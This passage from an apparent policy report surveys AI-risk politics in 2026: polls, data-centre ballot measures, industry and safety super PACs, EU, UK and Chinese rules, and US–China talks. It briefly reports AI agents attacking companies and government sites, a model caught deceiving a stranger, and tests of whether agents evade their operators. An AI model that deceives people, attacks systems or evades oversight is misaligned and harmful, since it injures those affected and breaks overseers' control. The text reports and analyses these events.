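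Fox News asked the most direct question about control. Its report, *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. The ABC poll asked about something closer to gradual loss of control, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Some of them may have been thinking only of everyday reliance on AI, such as students who can't write an essay without a chatbot.

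| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March | 1,004 registered voters | Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans | 52% | Not reported | 58% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 72% | 61% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% | 40% | 24% |
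| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 55% |

Politico sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote, not by party. ABC put some of its questions to only half the sample, which makes its party figures less precise.

Support for regulation is broader than fear of extinction. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Majorities in both parties had said much the same in an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey in February and March. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

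Support for a halt depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which 47% chose, while 30% wanted development to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. The audits and standards in the milder bills therefore have much firmer public support than the pause that Sanders and Casar propose.

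Few people treated the danger as a political priority before the summer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher. Perhaps they thought politicians could do nothing about it, or perhaps the belief they reported to the pollster doesn't affect how they act.

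### Data centres on the ballot

In November voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Bloomberg's count, in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), is 43 cities. The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to an outright ban in Ohio. The 41 also include a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

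In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in the Talking Points Memo article, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. When people explained why in their own words, 28% of the answers mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of these people wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the argument about loss of control, but most of the opposition was about water, noise and bills.

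The two kinds of opposition overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre. But the two kinds call for different policies. A town that rejects a data centre avoids the noise, but this doesn't make the AI model any safer if the company builds in the next county instead.

In NBC's exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues report. Because the question combined the two subjects, someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would both have said yes. CBS's exit poll asked about data centres alone and also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, so concern about data centres may account for much of NBC's result.

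Voters also readily call issues major factors. CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten said this of government corruption. When NBC asked for the single most important issue, 39% named the economy and 32% the state of democracy, according to early figures in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*. AI wasn't among the published answers, which add up to 100%, so it probably wasn't an option. The result therefore can't show how important voters thought AI was.

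Data centres may still have helped Democrats. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

### Two networks of campaign money

Most of the AI campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future (2025) says it supports candidates who want a "consistent national regulatory framework", and it opposes a patchwork of state laws. It has a Democratic arm (Think Big),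 a Republican arm (American Mission), and a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

Public First, on the other side, campaigns for stricter rules. Its founders are two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which drew on Federal Election Commission records, reported that the group's committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Getting that much of its money from one frontier company invites suspicion of regulatory capture, even if Anthropic's motives are sincere.

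The totals are uncertain. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). After the election, Bloomberg counted at least $54 million in spending by the network. Public First says it spent over $63 million. The table shows some of the main races, using figures from Bloomberg, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News).

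| Candidate and race | Industry-backed groups | Safety-minded groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic House primary, New York | $8 million against | $15 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic House primary, North Carolina | None reported | Over $1.6 million for | Won |
| Scott Wiener, House, California | None reported | $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
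| Darline Graham, Republican, Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for | None reported | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, House, Montana | Over $500,000 for | Guardrails Alliance spent against him | Lost |

Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first major target. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but Bores still lost the June primary. The race is therefore a poor example of money deciding an election. It also doesn't prove that the attacks on Bores failed, since nobody knows how he would have done without them.

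The victory also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

### What the money bought

Bloomberg counted 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future as elected (85%), with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). But Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Those losses don't show that voters rejected its policies, because 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans in general.

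The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret. One of the network's first advertisements praises Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and never directly mentions AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*), so a voter persuaded by it hasn't expressed a view on AI regulation. Both networks also spent mainly on primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of filings, cited by HR NEWS.

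Campaign money also did not guarantee that candidates would side with the funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the group supported most, wants federal guardrails.

Election results can't measure influence over people who already hold office, such as a legislator who quietly drops a bill for fear of a primary challenge. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, thinks the network wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* says that soon after the attacks on Bores began, New York's governor was reported to be considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show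 that the advertisements influenced the governor.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money from now on. He may be right about how they campaign, but the industry only needs to block or weaken bills, which is much easier than passing them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded reformers of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Leading the Future could therefore lose most of its close races and still get much of what it wants.

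### Campaigners on the left and right

Advocacy groups are trying to turn general unease into pressure for specific rules. Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier development, launched a seven-figure campaign in early December modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, AP reported. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks politicians who would "let it rip" already know their position is untenable. One difficulty with the comparison is that the freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop, not just the United States.

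Other groups want weaker measures. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, asks for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. These demands are much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a freeze.

Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the September assembly, which showed that left and right can share a platform. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders's complaint there that a handful of the world's richest people make nearly all the decisions about AI. A conservative populist could agree with that. But agreeing that technology billionaires have too much power doesn't settle who should have it instead. Conservative Ladies of America, which objected even to Utah's AI bill, would probably dislike a new federal department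 more.

Trump's voters are divided. In Politico's poll, 44% of them favoured a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, while Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Conservative organisers therefore have many potential supporters among Trump's voters, but they can't claim to speak for all of them.

### Whether party loyalty changes opinion

Opinion about AI has started to follow party lines, though more on trust than on policy. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had barely changed. People probably took cues from their party after Trump returned to office and embraced the industry. But 62% of Democrats and 57%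 of Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

Trump's "hoax" posts in September may have widened the gap between the parties. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought so. Republicans were more worried than the average voter in Fox's March poll, but less worried than the average adult in ABC's October poll. The pollsters worded their questions differently, which could explain part of the change.

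A survey experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would show Trump's posts to a random half of the participants, show the others something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same question. They could test a warning from Hinton or Amodei in the same way. Comparing polls from different months can't separate the explanations, because the Hugging Face attack, the executives' warnings and Trump's reply all came within about ten weeks.

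The ABC poll suggests that party loyalty has limits. About two thirds of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, including 80% of those who identify with his MAGA movement and 49% of the rest. But 54% of Republicans also said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so at least a fifth of Republicans must hold both views.

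## How other governments treat the risk

European Union officials have the legal power to take a dangerous model off the market. Britain tests frontier models closely but can't stop a company from releasing one. China's leaders often call for human control of AI, though their binding rules mostly concern the content chatbots produce for the public.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
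| Developers' duties on loss of control | Assess and limit the risk, and report serious incidents | None in law, though companies let a government institute test their models | None specific, though official guidance describes the danger |
| Power to stop a release | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | Regulators can keep a chatbot from the public, mainly because of its content |
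| Main dispute | How much regulation European companies can afford | Whether ministers should legislate | Little open dispute, because leaders want both control and fast growth |

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could do large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The news site Arab48 notes that releasing a model openly does not exempt its developer from these duties.

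The Act mentions loss of control only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The recital refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023. A company reading only the Act's binding articles could conclude that the danger is too speculative to assess.

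The 2025 Code of Practice rules out that reading for companies that sign it. Its safety chapter names four risks that a signatory must examine in every covered model: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Before releasing an AI agent, for example, a company must describe how the agent might evade its operators, test whether it has the ability and the tendency to do so, and compare the result with a limit the company set beforehand. If the risk is above the limit, the company must add safeguards or withhold the agent. It must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and must normally bring in independent evaluators.

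Signatories to the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must report such a breach even if nobody was hurt, so the code covers incidents like the attack on Hugging Face better than California's SB 53 does.

The code has two weaknesses. Companies set their own limits, so a careless company can choose lenient ones. The Act also applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap.

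OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it complies.

### What the Commission has done since August

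The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its new powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office sent safety questions to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of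 EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies to its request for information, which was not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

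Virkkunen doesn't justify these rules by the risk of human extinction. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that companies' warnings about it could be part of their marketing. But she added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, a standard that applies whether or not the warnings are sincere. She sees cybersecurity as the main current danger, and expects biological weapons and terrorists' use of AI to become more serious later.

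### Pressure to loosen the Act

Europeans also make the competition argument, but most who do want Europe to catch up with the United States and China, not to preserve a lead. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act by two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, and Mistral still signed the code of practice.

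Businesses had more success in delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027. The systemic-risk duties remain in place. So far, the campaign for competitiveness has weakened the parts of the Act that have least to do with losing control of AI.

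Virkkunen wants faster development as well as regulation. She told reporters that the most important task was to speed up work on European models so that Europe didn't depend on American and Chinese ones. An American politician who talked like this might support Sacks. An official in Brussels can hold both positions because most of the leading companies are foreign, so strict rules for frontier models put relatively little burden on European developers. That may change if Mistral or another European company reaches the frontier.

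### Britain's tester without powers

The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has tested many frontier models, and caught one deceiving a stranger in July 2026, but it works only with developers' consent. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the institute has no statutory power, and that regulators can neither test a model before release nor block one that poses unacceptable risks. A company could therefore refuse the institute's request to delay the launch of an unsafe model.

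Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but its government still hasn't introduced a bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, either.

Parliamentarians have tried to fill the gap. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, would be as hard to apply in advance as the Sanders–Casar ban. The bill's most useful provision may therefore be the one on "precursors", the resources and inputs someone could use to build superintelligence. The government would monitor and restrict these, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). They would probably include large amounts of computing power, which officials can measure.

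More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the ban in September. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had joined a milder call from ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

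Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed something closer to the American kill switch bill. His amendment to a cybersecurity bill would create what he called a "democratically accountable means" of halting a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea. Such a switch could turn off servers in Britain and cut British users off from a service, but it couldn't stop a model running in Texas. That limit is a good reason to seek an international agreement as well, though a domestic switch might still help a country whose hospitals were under attack.

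In its report, published on 14 September, the human rights committee calls for a much broader law. It wants a single regulator with the power to impose sanctions, stricter duties for riskier systems, and a ban on some uses of AI, such as subliminal techniques. Sobel, who is campaigning against superintelligence, also chairs this committee, but most of its proposals concern privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. A government could adopt nearly all of them and still do little about loss of control, unless it also gave the regulator power to test frontier models and block their release.

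Britain's parties don't clearly divide over AI regulation along American lines. Labour ministers oppose a ban that a Labour backbencher introduced, while Liberal Democrats and others press them to act. Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene and arguing that governments must step in whether or not the industry's warnings are genuine. The split is mainly between ministers, who want investment from American AI companies and good relations with Washington, and parliamentarians who don't have to negotiate for either.

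### What Chinese leaders say and regulate

Chinese sources report Xi Jinping calling for controls on AI, although Trump has claimed that Xi will put nothing in its way. In the summer of 2026 Xi called for AI to be "always under human control" and for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. He made a similar appeal at the White House in September. When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

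China's official guidance is more specific. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024, says that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A revised version in 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions treat the risk at least as seriously as the *International AI Safety Report* does, and far more seriously than Trump does. But companies can legally ignore them because they are only guidance.

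China's binding rules focus on risks other than loss of control. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Formally, this is approval before release, which no American law requires of an AI developer. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights. None is about a model evading its developer's control. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content. Under an amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, the state must improve its monitoring of AI risks, but the law doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

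So Trump is wrong about Xi's stated policy and about Chinese regulation in general, but he is closer to the truth about frontier development. A Chinese company can train a much more powerful model without first showing anyone that people could control it. In the decision rule that includes a rival, *d*, the extra danger if China takes the lead, therefore depends on what Chinese developers have to do rather than on what Xi says at summits.

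China's leaders also want to win the AI race. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, describes Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July as part of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. China therefore has the same division between control and speed as the United States, but it exists within official policy, without competing parties or elections to make it visible. The phrase "human control" may also mean something narrower in China. When the country's spy chief warned in September that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, he was worried about the Party's control of the country as well as human control of AI.

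Chinese officials are also suspicious of American warnings. In response to Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). But Amodei had also argued that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states and keep advanced chips from them, which a Chinese diplomat would oppose whatever he thought about superintelligence. Guo's criticism therefore doesn't show that Beijing considers the risk a hoax.

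### From Bletchley to the Security Council

The Bletchley summit in November 2023 was unusual because the United States, China and the EU all signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies, including a Chinese one, agreed to publish limits on the risks they would accept. As a last resort, each promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks within those limits. The promise wasn't legally binding, and less than two years later Anthropic, one of the 16, rewrote its own pledge to pause development.

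The host governments then gave safety less prominence, even in the names of the meetings. After Britain's "AI Safety Summit", France held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and India held an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. In Paris, where Vance gave his speech dismissing worries about safety, the leaders talked mostly about investment, access and sustainability. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain didn't. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

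There were reasonable arguments for shifting the summits' focus from loss of control to access and shared benefits. Countries without a frontier developer had more to say about access to AI than about the training of models in California, and governments that had never agreed on much could agree to share AI's benefits. But the shift came just before AI agents began attacking real companies, so governments had no agreed procedure for dealing with the agents.

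Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, the same day that Sanders introduced his ban. Technology executives urged the UN to act, according to the headline of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Altman has proposed that developers shouldn't train a system without a strong case that people could control it. This would be a demanding rule if the Council adopted it. Nine of the Council's 15 members would have to vote in favour, and none of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could vote against, so Trump's opposition alone would be enough to stop it.

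China says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Xinhua reported that Guo repeated this on 28 September and added that China was ready to keep talking to Washington. This position appeals to countries that feel excluded from decisions about AI, and China risks little by taking it as long as the United States blocks strong global rules. A draft treaty that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a better test of China's sincerity.

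In these meetings, governments divide along the same line as Americans do. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, Trump rejected global regulation. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said there that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Canada has no frontier company to rival OpenAI, so Carney would give up less than Trump by agreeing to limits.

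### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI they had reached before the new dialogue, and notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

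Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) considers the gap before then remarkable given the number of incidents involving frontier systems. Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September. They discussed AI during broader talks on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Including AI in these broader talks gives it powerful sponsors, but also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for a concession on chips or tariffs.

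After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese write "AI". The White House uses the new name for AI in general, so the difference is probably just branding. Neither passage defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in names. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company in July and later reached government websites in more than one country, and it isn't clear which of these events Washington would have had to report.

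Even so, an incident channel could be valuable. A scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a badly run test, a call from Washington could prevent retaliation. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges about testing methods. Bessent's aims were also modest. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, besides the work on testing and the incident channel, he wanted the November talks to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgment in control.

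The American side made two claims of progress from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. The reported agreement also concerns what armies choose to delegate to machines, so it wouldn't have applied to any of the year's incidents at AI companies.

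Trump made the second claim at the White House on 20 November, a day after rejecting "globalist regulation". He said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies more than to limits themselves. A deal between two leaders would suit his preference for personal control over AI policy. It would also weaken his argument that an American law would hand the lead to China.

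Bessent sees no such change of direction. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, in the interview about the military agreement, he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the negotiators were due to meet again on 27 November, but it is unclear whether they did.

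## How far belief in the risk predicts a policy position

As one would expect, some people who fear losing control of AI want regulation, and some who doubt the danger want speed. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, who championed the moratorium on state AI laws, told Raw Story in September 2026 that the companies' warnings looked like "rent-seeking", meaning an attempt to use the government to shut out competitors.

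Belief in the risk does not always predict a policy position. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, as O'Brien reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025). The following June he defended new data centres by asking listeners to imagine their grandchildren "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China", according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*.

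| | Wants binding limits on developers | Wants their own side to keep building |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the risk seriously | Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon signed the October 2025 call, O'Brien reported. | Beck defended data centres in June 2026 because of China, Media Matters reported. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead. |
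| Doubts it | Gary Marcus, who thinks extinction unlikely, asked a Senate committee in 2023 for safety reviews before release. In 2026 the EU's Henna Virkkunen said extinction warnings could be marketing while her officials enforced the AI Act, cash.ch reported. | Cruz dismissed the warnings in September 2026, Raw Story reported. Trump called an AI takeover a hoax the same month. |

Some of these placements are debatable. Beck could want both American data centres and no superintelligence without contradiction, since data centres also run ordinary AI. Anthropic wants to stay ahead of China but also asks for binding laws, so it belongs partly in the left-hand column.

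"Doubts it" is also a rough label, because a person can dismiss one AI risk and be alarmed by another. *Why They Disagree* covers 1,943 conclusions that podcast speakers drew about AI's risks, more than half of which involved several topics. One speaker thought the danger came from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from systems being too capable. The study counts this as optimism about existential risk and pessimism about safety and reliability. Marcus holds much the same combination of views.

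### Why agreeing on the risk doesn't settle the policy

The probability of catastrophe is only one of several things a person has to judge to apply the decision rule. The table uses invented values for two people considering the same rule. As before, 8.2 billion lives are at stake and a catastrophe is 4 percentage points more likely if China leads.

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without the rule | 5% | 0.5% |
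| Share of it that the rule removes | 10% | 10% |
| Expected deaths averted | 41 million | 4.1 million |
| Deaths caused by delay | 1 million | 1 million |
| How much the rule raises the chance that China leads | 15 points | 0 points |
| Expected deaths caused by that | 49 million | 0 |
| Position on the rule | Against | For |

The worried person thinks the danger is ten times greater, yet opposes the rule because she expects it to put China ahead. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar argument to Raw Story. He said the United States didn't need to slow down "because China's not slowing down", but that companies should focus their engineering on safety. He also wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products, so it isn't clear how large he thinks the danger is.

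Someone who sees no chance of humanity losing control of AI can still support a rule that does some other good. An audit might reveal that a chatbot encourages suicide, or make a powerful company accountable to outsiders. If these benefits outweigh the rule's drawbacks, it is worth having even if there is no risk of catastrophe. People who want strict rules because of corporate power or present harms usually reason this way.

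Concern about corporate power can also make winning the AI race seem less valuable. Matt Walsh, a host at the conservative Daily Wire, asked in May 2026 what good winning would do if it impoverished millions of people and gave surveillance tools to bureaucrats and "Big Tech oligarchs". His objection would hold even if AI could not escape control, though Media Matters doesn't quote him doubting that it could.

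People can also disagree about who should enforce a rule. People who think a future government would abuse the power to block AI models will see the rule as more harmful, however dangerous they think AI is. This disagreement was central to the reaction to the call that Beck signed.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly supports building it.

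A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), changes this to "most", which would cover considerably more systems. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the lack of a legal definition by saying that the wording of laws could wait until there was the political will to pass them.

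The signatories came from across American politics. Bannon and Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman. Others included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan; and scientists including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and counted over 50,000 names. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015.

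People signed the call to ban superintelligence for different reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that companies' AI would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Someone could share his complaint without expecting any machine to escape control, so even signing the call is imperfect evidence that a person fears losing control of superintelligence.

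They also differed on what they were asking for. The Center for AI Safety described the proposal as a moratorium, but Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Beyer asked developers and policymakers to "consider the potential danger", which is much weaker than a prohibition. Media Matters reports that in May 2026 Bannon joined more than 60 Trump allies in urging the government to test and approve AI models, while Beck was soon defending data centres. Left and right had agreed that the danger was serious enough to justify a prohibition, but they could sign the statement without agreeing on who would enforce the prohibition or what to do about China.

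### Who refused, and why

Tegmark told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He sympathised with them because they were "stuck in this race to the bottom" and felt they couldn't let a rival overtake them. Neither O'Brien nor Hardin names any of these executives among the signatories.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which did not commit their companies to anything. The prohibition called for in 2025 would have stopped something several of them were openly trying to build, so they could have believed in the danger just as strongly as before and still been unwilling to sign the call for it.

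Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, had a more principled objection. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he argued that a prohibition would work only with global coordination, and that the organisation enforcing it would have almost unchecked power. He would have kept quiet if the statement's signatories had opposed superintelligence forever, but he objected to banning it until it was proven safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had seen the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

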